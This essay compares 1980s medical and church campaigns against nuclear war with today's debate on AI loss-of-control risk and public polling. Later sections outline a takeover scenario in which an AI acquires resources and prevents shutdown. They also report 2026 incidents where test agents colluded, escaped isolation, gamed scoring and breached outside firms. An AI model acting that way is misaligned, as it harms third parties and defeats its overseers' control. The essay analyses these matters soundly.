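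PSR urged hospitals to refuse, and some did. A member of the planning board at Cambridge City Hospital in Massachusetts said that taking part "could be interpreted as pro-nuclear" (Baughman (1981), in *Hospital Rejects War Injury Plan*). Stanford University Hospital's board also declined, as The Harvard Crimson's *Pentagon Health Plan* reported. The Sisters of Mercy of Burlingame, California, told the hospitals they sponsored not to sign, because they believed a conventional war would inevitably become nuclear. The University of California gave more bureaucratic reasons, citing state privacy law and its hospitals' existing emergency programmes.

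The American Medical Association and the American Hospital Association both endorsed the plan, and most of the publicity about refusals is misleading about how hospitals responded. Hospitals had pledged 19,000 beds by October 1981, according to *Making the Unthinkable Appear Routine* (Flower and Jacob, 1982), an article by two health-care and union activists who opposed the plan. Pledges almost doubled while the protest was at its height, and the following March the Pentagon reported nearly 36,000 beds from 433 hospitals, according to Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1982).

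The two sides disagreed first about what the beds were for. John Beary, a Pentagon health official, denied that the plan was meant for a limited nuclear war. His predecessor, John Moxley, had also described it as a plan for conventional war, but added that such a war could escalate to the use of tactical nuclear weapons and that "planning must, of course, consider that possibility". PSR thought the number of beds showed that the plan was meant for nuclear war. By its count, the Pentagon could already draw on 112,000 beds, including those of the Veterans Administration, and the plan would bring the total to 162,000. That was more than the 153,000 American casualties PSR counted for the whole Vietnam War.

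PSR's inference is weak. A conventional war against the Soviet army in Europe could have been far bloodier than Vietnam, and the casualties would have arrived within weeks instead of over many years. Military planners said they had based their forecast on newer conventional weapons and on the fighting between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Moxley's remark is better evidence that the Pentagon had nuclear casualties in mind, but it shows only that planners had thought about escalation, and they would have been negligent not to.

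The Army's supporters accused the doctors of abandoning their patients. *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care*, a statement by the Association of the United States Army, charged that doctors sworn to preserve life had "put political goals ahead of concern for the lives of fellow citizens" in uniform. Brigadier General William Winkler, who commanded an Army medical centre in San Francisco, compared soldiers to firemen. He argued that a fireman does not choose what kind of fire he must fight, and that it is too late to plan once the fire has started.

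"Abandonment" is too strong a word for what the hospitals did. In medical ethics it normally means that a doctor stops treating a patient who still needs care, without arranging for someone else to take over. In 1982 these soldiers were not yet wounded, and a hospital that refused to sign could still have admitted them if war came. The plan also called for beds that were normally occupied, so hospitals would have had to discharge civilians who were not critically ill. Flower and Jacob expected the poor to suffer most, since many depended on crowded public hospitals. Still, Winkler was right about planning, because if thousands of casualties had arrived at unprepared hospitals, some who could have lived would probably have died.

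The refusals seem harder to justify by the doctors' own argument, which starts from the impossibility of treatment, because hospitals can treat soldiers with bullet and shrapnel wounds. *The Family Physician and Nuclear War* rejected medical planning for a nuclear attack on the United States, but said that its criticism did not apply to the Pentagon's plan so far as the plan dealt only with military casualties from abroad.

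A refusal therefore counted as prevention only if it made war less likely. Coleman thought it might. He believed the plan led the public to think medicine could cope with the next war, and so subtly encouraged preparations for a catastrophic one. J. Alexander McMahon, president of the American Hospital Association, replied that he could not understand how anyone believed that refusing to take part could deter nuclear war. McMahon's position seems stronger. Leaders might take greater risks if they expected good care for the wounded, but nobody offered evidence that 50,000 hospital beds would affect their decisions, and the Soviet Union had little reason to care about the beds.

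Coleman also argued that nobody could morally treat a conventional war as a separate case, because it might escalate. That doesn't follow. The risk of escalation is a strong reason to avoid the war, but it doesn't justify leaving the first casualties without hospital beds.

A hospital could have agreed to treat conventional casualties while stating publicly that no one could cope with a nuclear war. Archbishop John Quinn of San Francisco came close to this position when he asked Catholic hospitals to oppose the system "if" it rested on the illusion that there could be an effective medical response to nuclear war. A conditional refusal like this keeps both the duty to treat and the duty to warn, whereas an outright refusal gives up some of the duty to treat for a very uncertain gain in prevention.

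### Is it every doctor's duty?

Lee and colleagues claim that most physicians today do not see this work as their duty. They say so in the opening of a 2025 commentary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, which discusses an imaginary case. They cite no survey, so it is better to treat the claim as an informed impression than as a finding. It is plausible because of the obstacles they list. Campaigning takes time away from patients and research, it seldom attracts funding, and political disagreement can harm a doctor's career.

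The question of whether doctors have a duty to help prevent nuclear war has been compared with an argument about guns. In 2018 the National Rifle Association told doctors who spoke about gun violence to "stay in their lane", and doctors who treated gunshot wounds answered that this was their lane. Those doctors could point to patients they had seen that week. Very few doctors alive today have treated anyone injured by a nuclear weapon, which may be one reason the duty seems remote to them even if the argument for it is sound.

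Lee and colleagues also consider the objection that work against nuclear war is supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. They worry that this view could endanger the public, and suggest that shaming doctors who neglect the issue might be justified when billions of lives are at stake. This goes too far, especially since the actions they recommend include supporting a no-first-use policy and opposing a bill to modernise the American arsenal. Doctors who deny that nuclear war would overwhelm hospitals are ignoring the evidence, but medical training doesn't equip doctors to judge whether modern weapons help to prevent war, and those on either side of that question may be mistaken.

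Doctors also need not all carry out the duty to protect life in the same way. Most surgeons never investigate an epidemic, and nobody accuses them of neglect, because the profession makes sure that some doctors do. The argument from prevention supports a similar arrangement for nuclear war. Medical bodies should make sure that some members study the danger and explain it to the public, but a doctor who spends her career on her own patients has not failed in her duty.

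## Hiroshima as evidence, and the lack of an equivalent for AI

Doctors who predicted that hospitals could not cope with a nuclear war could draw on evidence from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The bombing left witnesses, photographs, and measurements of what a nuclear weapon does to people. Nothing comparable exists for loss of control over AI.

### What doctors measured

Two days after the bombing, the Imperial Army Medical College and a Tokyo military hospital sent doctors to Hiroshima. According to the National Library of Medicine (2015), they treated patients and collected data for months. Photographs in their report show a woman whose burns matched the pattern of her clothing.

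Later researchers worked out how the chance of dying fell with distance from the point directly below the explosion. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Bomb Damage of Hiroshima* gives these figures, computed from a medical study published in 1956:

| Distance | People present | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | 31,200 | 86% | 10% |
| 1 to 2.5 km | 144,800 | 27% | 37% |
| 2.5 to 5 km | 80,300 | 2% | 25% |

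By 2011 the main research programme on atomic bomb survivors, which the Japanese and American governments came to fund equally, had run for 63 years (*Long-term Radiation-Related Health Effects in a Unique Human Population* (2011)). Doctors who campaigned in the 1980s used such work. A 1982 book listed by IPPNW has chapters on the immediate medical effects at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and on survivors' burns.

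The data still had gaps. To predict deaths from radiation, researchers need to know the dose that kills half the people exposed to it. According to the physicist Rotblat (1986), in *Acute Radiation Mortality in a Nuclear War*, researchers had put this dose at 600 rad to the bone marrow. They had rejected the data from the two Japanese cities, the largest body of evidence on humans, and relied on data from animals and a few accidents. Many of the accident victims had received extensive medical treatment that people in a ruined city would not get, so forecasts based on 600 rad probably counted too few deaths.

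The American College of Physicians wrote in its 1982 paper that the bomb killed 65 of Hiroshima's 150 doctors outright, wounded most of the others, and left 1,654 of 1,780 nurses dead or too badly injured to work. The journalist John Hersey had published the same numbers in 1946, in nearly the same words, in a passage reproduced by Muckraker Farm (1946). The College's bibliography lists his book, so it probably took the numbers from him.

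Hiroshima's own records give a different count. Hiroshima for Peace's *The Physicians’ Struggle* reports that 298 physicians were in the city, because the prefecture had forbidden them to evacuate, and that 60 of them died. That is 20 percent of the doctors, compared with 43 percent on Hersey's figures. This large difference hardly affects the College's conclusion, because the city's count still shows that the bomb affected 90 percent of the physicians and that only 28 of those who treated the injured were unhurt themselves.

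At first the doctors could only put oil or an antiseptic on burns, but the same account also describes 53 temporary relief stations and rescue teams arriving from neighbouring prefectures and from as far away as Osaka. Hiroshima is a fair guide to one bomb on one city, but it probably gives too hopeful a picture of a large war, because few places would still be standing to send help.

### Witnesses whom churches and doctors could recognise

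Hersey's article filled the New Yorker's issue of 31 August 1946. The editors explained that "few of us have yet comprehended" the weapon's destructive power (The National WWII Museum's *The Legacy of John Hersey’s “Hiroshima”*). Of the six survivors Hersey followed, two were doctors, one was a minister and one was a Jesuit priest (Richie 2009, *The pure horror of Hiroshima*). The others were a widowed seamstress and a young factory worker.

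Four of the six survivors did the same kind of work as the people who would later draft resolutions for American churches and medical associations. When *Hiroshima* opens, Dr Terufumi Sasaki is carrying a blood specimen along a hospital corridor, Father Wilhelm Kleinsorge is reading a Jesuit magazine, and the Reverend Kiyoshi Tanimoto, pastor of the Hiroshima Methodist Church, is about to unload a handcart. An American surgeon or Methodist pastor could easily picture himself in their place. Hersey probably arrived at this mix by luck rather than through a plan to win over American institutions, since Kleinsorge had introduced him to other survivors.

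The story reached many people who never saw the magazine. The American Broadcasting Company (ABC) aired a condensed version on the radio in four parts, and about fifty newspapers got permission to serialise it (Aphelis' *Noiseless Flash*).

Hiroshima's doctors became witnesses too. The Hiroshima City Medical Association recalls that most of them could only apply zinc oxide to burns and watch people die, that they gradually became less sensitive to death, and that many still feel guilty. It describes this guilt as the starting point of their appeal to abolish nuclear weapons. Their testimony that treatment failed is hard to dismiss because they had tried to treat the victims, but it can't show that abolition would be safe.

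### From one small bomb to a large war

Hiroshima was far from American audiences, and its bomb was far smaller than those of 1980, so PSR speakers described a modern explosion over the city where they were speaking, as the group's founders had done for Boston in 1962. They also used medical language. Helen Caldicott, PSR's president, told 180 people in San Francisco in April 1981 that they were living on a "terminally ill planet" that needed intensive care (Synapse).

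Applying Hiroshima's death rates to another city and another bomb requires scaling the blast. The distance at which a blast has a given strength grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's power. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tons of TNT. A one-megaton bomb is about 67 times as powerful, and the cube root of 67 is about 4, so blast of the same strength reaches about four times as far and covers about sixteen times the area. If blast were all that mattered, the zone in which 86 percent of people died would have a radius of 4 km instead of 1 km.

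The blast rule is only a rough guide to a larger bomb's overall effects. Dangerous heat spreads further than the rule predicts, while the initial burst of radiation gains much less range because the air absorbs it. A bomb that explodes on the ground also causes heavy local fallout, whereas the Hiroshima bomb caused little because it exploded high above the city.

Going from one city to a full nuclear exchange is a much bigger step. In his memoir, *Prescription for Survival*, Lown writes that people widely acknowledged the danger but did not comprehend it, because comprehension usually stops where experience does and "the world has not experienced multimegaton detonations". The superpowers had tested such bombs, but nobody had used one on a city. Hiroshima showed what one small weapon did to one city, not what a nuclear war would be like. The rest was extrapolation, although from physics and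 injuries that scientists understood fairly well.

Most Americans did not picture nuclear war very concretely. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies. When telephone interviewers asked people what they imagined, the typical answer had about twice as much abstract content as concrete, and more about material damage than about human suffering. One person said, "We'll just all be blown up." Hiroshima's survivors, by contrast, talked almost entirely about human misery.

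Antinuclear activists had more detailed images of nuclear war, such as people screaming and miles of rubble. They also thought about it for several minutes a day, and Fiske suggests that this habit created the images, which then presumably motivated them further. If so, vivid images of nuclear war may be partly a result of caring about it.

### What "The Day After" changed

On 20 November 1983 ABC broadcast "The Day After", a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. Its characters include farmers, airmen and a doctor who teaches at the university in Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million people watched it, according to Overpeck's *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (2012). The writer, Edward Hume, used PSR's short film "The Last Epidemic" and the government study that contains the Detroit projection as sources.

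Both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film *The Day After* to change minds. In a White House memo written after a preview, Hopkins (1983, *The Day After*) predicted that it "could have a significant effect on public opinion". Jerry Falwell called it a pre-emptive strike against deterrence. Freeze groups organised viewing parties and especially wanted to reach religious organisations, schools and colleges. PSR members appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the broadcast and cleared their schedules for the next day in case distressed viewers needed them. More than a hundred people, many of them visibly shaken, joined a discussion at a Methodist church in Kansas City, Kansas (*Citizens, scientists, US officials respond to 'The Day After'*, The Christian Science Monitor).

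The broadcast date of *The Day After* was known in advance, so researchers could question people before and after they saw it. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys that evening, before and after the broadcast. The film did not transform views of armaments or nuclear war, and the one surprise was that it helped President Reagan. Fiske cites more than a dozen papers that found no effect on what people wanted the government to do. She points out that 77 percent already supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for an increase. Researchers who tested a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1970 also found no change in policy preferences.

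*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of the film *The Day After* and again afterwards. People thought about nuclear war more after the broadcast, though this faded after several weeks. They became more pessimistic about medical care, food and their own chances of survival. They also had less desire to survive a nuclear war and felt less able to help prevent one, yet more of them intended to do something about it, especially if they had seen the film. Many of the effects appeared in people who had not watched, so the publicity must have contributed.

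Fiske, who had read earlier papers from the same project, reported no effect on people's sense of political efficacy, so it is unclear whether the film discouraged them. Intentions are also weak evidence of action. The people who contacted PSR and similar groups mostly wanted information. Reagan later wrote that the film had left him "greatly depressed", but Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy.

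The film came too late to explain why churches and doctors took up the issue. The College had adopted its paper the year before, and the Catholic bishops had voted in May. The film is a better test of the general idea that showing people a vivid disaster will change their politics, and the evidence went against it. Institutions seem to have found measured effects more useful than images, since a committee can put the number of surviving nurses into a position paper and draw a conclusion from it.

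### Psychic numbing

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton suggested why horror might not lead to action. He interviewed survivors in Hiroshima in 1962 and found that many had very soon stopped feeling anything, although they could see clearly what was happening around them. He called this psychic numbing, and later argued that people living under the threat of nuclear war protect themselves in a similar way.

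A campaigner's images may wake people up if they are numb because they have never really pictured the danger. If numbness is a defence against images that are too painful, however, more images may make it worse. One group that formed around "The Day After" took the hopeful view and planned forums to release the power "trapped behind people's psychic numbing and despair". But some viewers said the film had numbed them, and Overpeck mentions students at a Catholic high school in Maryland who seemed too numb to discuss it the next day.

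Lifton's description of numbing fits the Hiroshima doctors who grew less sensitive to death. The evidence that it fits the general public is weaker. In one Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, on average. Most Americans expected to die in such a war, but they seldom worried about it. Numbing would explain this, but so would ordinary political behaviour. Most people do very little about any public issue, and there was no evidence that they expected to make a difference to this one. Therapists found deep fear in some patients, who may not have been typical. Fiske thought in-depth interviews with a representative sample could settle the question, but nobody had done them.

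Activists also differed from other people in believing that citizens working together could reduce the danger, and in having support from family and friends. A church or medical society can provide that kind of support without showing people pictures of a burned city.

### What loss of control asks people to imagine

In a typical story about losing control of AI, a company builds a system that is better than people at most kinds of work. Training gives the system aims its developers didn't intend, and nobody notices in time. The system acquires computers, money or influence, which would help it with almost any aim, and stops people from switching it off. It then pursues its aims in ways that kill people or permanently take away their power to decide their own future.

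To imagine an AI catastrophe, an audience has to accept several unfamiliar steps, and the last one is usually vague. A PSR speaker could say what would kill people at each distance from the explosion. Someone speaking about AI can describe a pathogen or a collapse of the power grid, but any specific scenario tends to sound like science fiction, and without one the audience has nothing to picture. Deliberate misuse is easier to imagine, because a pandemic that someone started with the help of AI would look like any other, and most adults have lived through one.

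No past case shows the whole sequence, and it is hard to see how one could. If people regain control, sceptics can reasonably say that the safeguards worked, and if they never do, there may be nobody left to study what happened. A full nuclear exchange would have posed the same problem, but Hiroshima had already provided a smaller case, and physicists knew roughly how to scale up its effects. There is no equivalent of the cube-root rule for extrapolating from a small failure of today's AI systems to a catastrophe with more capable ones, and experts disagree about whether such failures would lead to catastrophe at all.

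### The agent incidents of 2026

The nearest thing to a past case is a series of incidents in 2026 involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly.

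These incidents showed that agents can get past the limits their developers set, work together to do so, and break into the systems of outsiders who had no part in the test. OpenAI later contained its agents, so the incidents are not evidence that people would be unable to regain control.

A breach without injuries makes a weak image, because a photographer could show little except log entries on a screen. Security engineers are best placed to describe it, whereas Hersey could draw on the accounts of surgeons and clergymen in Hiroshima. Doctors and pastors have no victims to treat or bury, so they can't speak about the breach from their own work.

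The Hugging Face attack is also a different kind of evidence from Hiroshima. Hiroshima showed how terrible a nuclear explosion is, but it showed little about how likely another one was, because only one side in that war had the bomb. The attack shows something about how control can fail, but almost nothing about how bad a larger failure would be. It resembles the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which were frightening because everyone already knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city. People who hear about the agents have no comparable knowledge of what AI could do, and may take the story for an ordinary case of hacking.

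### How people respond to accounts of AI risk

Few studies have examined how the public responds to different accounts of AI risk. The largest is probably *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. But participants were much more worried about the immediate harms throughout. This fits the idea that people respond more to what they can picture, though they may also just think those harms are more likely.

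*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is closer in design to the research on "The Day After". On 11 March 2026, the researchers surveyed the audience of a science book talk at Harvard before and after the event. They asked about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, how confident people were in their answers, and how much priority the world should give to preventing one. They also examined whether views shifted differently among people new to the subject and people who already knew it. A survey like this can show that a talk and discussion changed people's minds, but it can't isolate which part of the event changed them, and people who go to a book talk about AI are not typical of the public.

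Another experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), tested the effect of wording by surveying participants before and after they read packets of text. The topics included loss of human control, the replacement of workers and the effectiveness of safety testing. Participants also ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for a harm. This ranking matters because the easiest way to make AI risk vivid is to describe the system as a villain with a mind of its own. That description might give an audience something to picture, but it might also lead them to blame the machine instead of the company that built it.

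None of these studies compared a vivid account of losing control of AI with an abstract account of the same events. If the research on nuclear films is any guide, a vivid account would make people think about AI more for a few weeks but leave their policy views largely unchanged. However, support for a mutual freeze was already high before "The Day After" and had been steady for decades. Opinions about AI policy are probably less settled, so a film about AI might change them more.

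## A threat to everyone, and how far its facts were agreed

People who campaigned against nuclear war often said that it threatened everyone, and people who warn about AI now say the same. The phrase runs together four separate claims:

1. Exposure: if the disaster came, it would reach everyone.
2. Effects: people agree on what it would do.
3. Likelihood: people agree on how probable it is.
4. Remedy: people agree on what to do about it.

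The residents of a town may all live on a flood plain and all know what two metres of water does to a house. They may still disagree about whether to expect such a flood every ten years or every five hundred, and about whether to build a wall or move away.

### How exposure helps a divided membership

Large churches and medical associations have members who vote for different parties. When one of them takes a position on taxes, some members gain and others lose, and those who lose may reasonably ask why they support the organization. Warning about a danger to everyone avoids this problem. Nuclear war would threaten Republican and Democratic surgeons alike, so their association can warn about it on behalf of both.

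This advantage applied to warning about nuclear war, but not to proposing a remedy. In 1981 the American Medical Association limited itself to warning when it promised to educate people about the medical consequences of nuclear war. A body that endorsed the nuclear freeze took the side of members who thought a freeze was safe against those who thought it was dangerous.

Some individual members had mixed views. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* describes a Gallup poll that the National Association of Evangelicals commissioned. Most evangelicals approved of Reagan's nuclear arms policies but would also have supported a freeze under the right conditions. On several key questions, between a quarter and a third had no opinion, about ten percentage points more than among the general public. The association could have spoken for nearly all of these people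 in opposing nuclear war, but not in taking a side on the freeze.

However, being exposed to a threat doesn't give any particular institution a reason to act. People easily leave a problem that affects everyone for somebody else to solve. Exposure removes an objection to speaking, but the motive has to come from elsewhere, such as doctrine or professional duty.

### Nuclear war in 1982

Almost nobody disputed that nuclear war threatened all Americans. Soviet missiles could reach any American city, and fallout would drift over places that no missile had hit.

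People also largely agreed about the effects of a single explosion. The American College of Physicians could take its figures for Detroit from a study the Defense Department had helped with. They disagreed about survival. Civil defence officials claimed that much of the population could live through a nuclear war if people left the cities in time or dug shelters. T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer that everybody would make it if there were enough shovels. But even Jones did not deny that the blast and fallout would kill people who stayed in the open.

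The likelihood of war was much less certain. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (March 1982) reported that communities and policymakers were debating whether it had increased. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said that agreeing to a freeze then would invite a nuclear attack, while freeze campaigners thought that the administration's arms build-up made war more likely. The two sides could therefore hardly agree on how likely war was without first agreeing on which policy would prevent it.

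Most Americans supported a nuclear freeze, but not if it gave the Soviet Union an advantage. In a 1982 New York Times/CBS poll, 72 percent supported freezing both arsenals at their present levels. Only 30 percent would have supported a freeze that allowed the Soviet Union an advantage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982). Reagan said a freeze would give the Soviet Union that advantage.

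Support for arms control was also broader than support for the freeze. The Congressional Research Service cited a Gallup poll in which more than three quarters of Americans favoured cutting both arsenals by half. The administration said it wanted reductions too, so people who favoured the cuts could have supported or opposed the freeze.

The votes that autumn were closer than the polls. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* reports that 30 percent of American voters considered freeze measures, in ten states and thirty-seven cities and counties. In New Jersey, where the ballot question specified a "mutual" freeze, the measure won in every county. Nukewatch, an antinuclear group, counted some 18 million votes across the country, about 60 percent of them in favor. That is a clear majority, but twelve points below the New York Times/CBS poll figure. The places that voted may have differed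 from the rest of the country, or some voters may have changed their minds after hearing the arguments against a freeze.

One of those arguments was that the Soviet Union might cheat. The Texas Observer (1982) answered that American intelligence on Soviet military production facilities was very detailed and that inspectors would need different methods for different weapons. This was reasonable, but a pastor or a surgeon could not check it.

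Many Americans also distrusted the campaign itself. In a poll that TIME published in late 1982, only 32 percent saw the freeze movement as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 percent in June, while 54 percent thought it consisted mostly of people who had often protested before. A church with many conservative members therefore had good reason to ask for a halt while keeping its distance from the campaign, as the Catholic bishops did. Even so, the bishops could not keep out of electoral politics. Their committee's second draft became public about a week before the November elections, and The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* introduced it to viewers as part of a campaign issue.

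In 1982 Americans agreed about who was at risk from nuclear war, mostly agreed about its effects, and disagreed about how likely it was. They agreed on a remedy only when they weren't asked about its conditions.

### AI risk in late 2026

As with nuclear war, everyone is exposed to AI risk, because if people lost control of AI, the consequences would reach even those who had never used it. Americans seem to share this concern. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

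People agree much less about the effects. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, mentioned new viruses, cyberattacks and chaos that a system could cause just by talking to people (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, described a more gradual threat in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He thinks people are handing AI more and more power, including decisions about whom to kill in war, as it automates the economy.

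Experts also count very different things as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. But their examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so an attack on banks that killed nobody could qualify. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including weapons, cyberattacks, environmental harm and unemployment. These experts agreed that AI could do great damage, but the study does not show that they expected people to lose control of it.

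The best-known estimates of likelihood come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. In 2023 it questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One version of the question asked how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance above 10 percent (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024)).

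AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent from 1,489 answers. The median doubled, which may mean that researchers had become more worried. But only about a tenth of the people contacted responded, and they may be unusually worried about the subject or interested in it.

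The question behind this result covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so a researcher could answer 10 percent while thinking extinction very unlikely. Campaigners sometimes make the result sound more alarming than it is. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects disaster if companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, with current methods. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he described the median view as roughly a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all".

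In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results in Romanian. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 percent found it somewhat plausible, and only 8 percent found it not at all plausible. Nearly 40 percent wanted the most advanced development slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which may describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping such development.

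Three American polls that autumn included questions about extinction or survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports one for Politico, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports one for ABC News and the Washington Post. The third is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Date | What it asked about | Result |
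|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| ABC/Post, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

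A campaigner can say that 17, 33 or 73 percent of Americans fear extinction from AI, depending on which poll they quote. The Blaze wrote that more than half believed AI could wipe out humanity, which is true only if you count those who chose "moderate". The Quinnipiac question measures concern, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could reasonably be very concerned about it.

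The parties also differed on likelihood in the ABC/Post poll, where 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's poll, however, 17 percent of each party thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

The public agrees more about remedies than about the danger. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred to slow down. Politico found that 48 percent favored a pause and 31 percent favored continuing. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on safety standards, because someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent may both want an outside test.

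This support may be as conditional as support for the freeze. Quinnipiac told people that standards might slow AI down, but did not ask them to suppose that China would get ahead as a result. Slightly fewer than half of Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought competing with China highly important, so the prospect of China getting ahead might reduce support for safety standards somewhat. A drop as large as the freeze's seems less likely, because companies could meet a safety standard without giving up the technology.

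### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. This was his personal view, and he considered the risk from existing models low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

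On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to control the pace of development. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. The Brazilian newspaper Correio Braziliense quotes him as saying he did not mean halting training or technical progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.

Four days later, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, asked its president to treat the development of AI as an emergency. Almost 200 researchers eventually signed the request. According to Times Higher Education, the signatories were mathematicians who wrote that AI models now matched the best human mathematicians in many parts of the subject. They thought it "highly likely" that the systems were comparably strong in fields such as cybersecurity and developing biological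 agents. They concluded that people must not dismiss warnings of extinction as "hype".

The letter resembles the doctors' argument about nuclear war. Mathematicians can judge how good an AI system is at mathematics, and most of them have no commercial reason to exaggerate. But they have no special knowledge of pathogens, or of whether a system that proves theorems would resist human control. Their letter is good evidence that AI capabilities are growing fast and much weaker evidence that this will end in extinction.

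Some critics thought the companies' warnings were too mild. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about one half, said companies could simply stop on their own. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, observed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

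### Those who think the danger overstated

President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a hoax, and said that a conspiracy against AI and data centres would please only China. His claim about China is an argument against slowing down, but it gives no reason to think that people will stay in control of AI.

The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein also denied the danger, from the opposite political side. She sees no risk that superintelligence is coming, and fears what authoritarian people will do with the software. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers fears of an unstoppable takeover overblown. He thinks the biggest danger is that a few organisations will take control of AI and the information everyone receives.

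Sceptics have some evidence for their view. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that some systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, including ones that improve their ability to make further changes, but that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Many of the fastest scenarios for losing control depend on such an acceleration. Even Hinton, who finds a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", says nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

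Other critics make the narrower charge that talk of doomsday distracts people from harms AI is already causing. This looks wrong about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect in their experiments, and more people in the ABC/Post poll saw a high risk of job losses (65 percent) than of extinction. The charge may still be right about institutions, since a church committee that spends a year on extinction has less time for unemployment.

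Critics also suspect that frightening stories will lead to rules that favour the largest companies over small competitors. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told an interviewer to be wary of what she said because a laboratory paid her. But a company's interest in a warning doesn't make the warning false, and it can't explain why Coxon resigned or why the mathematicians wrote their letter.

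### A quarrel about policy or about the facts

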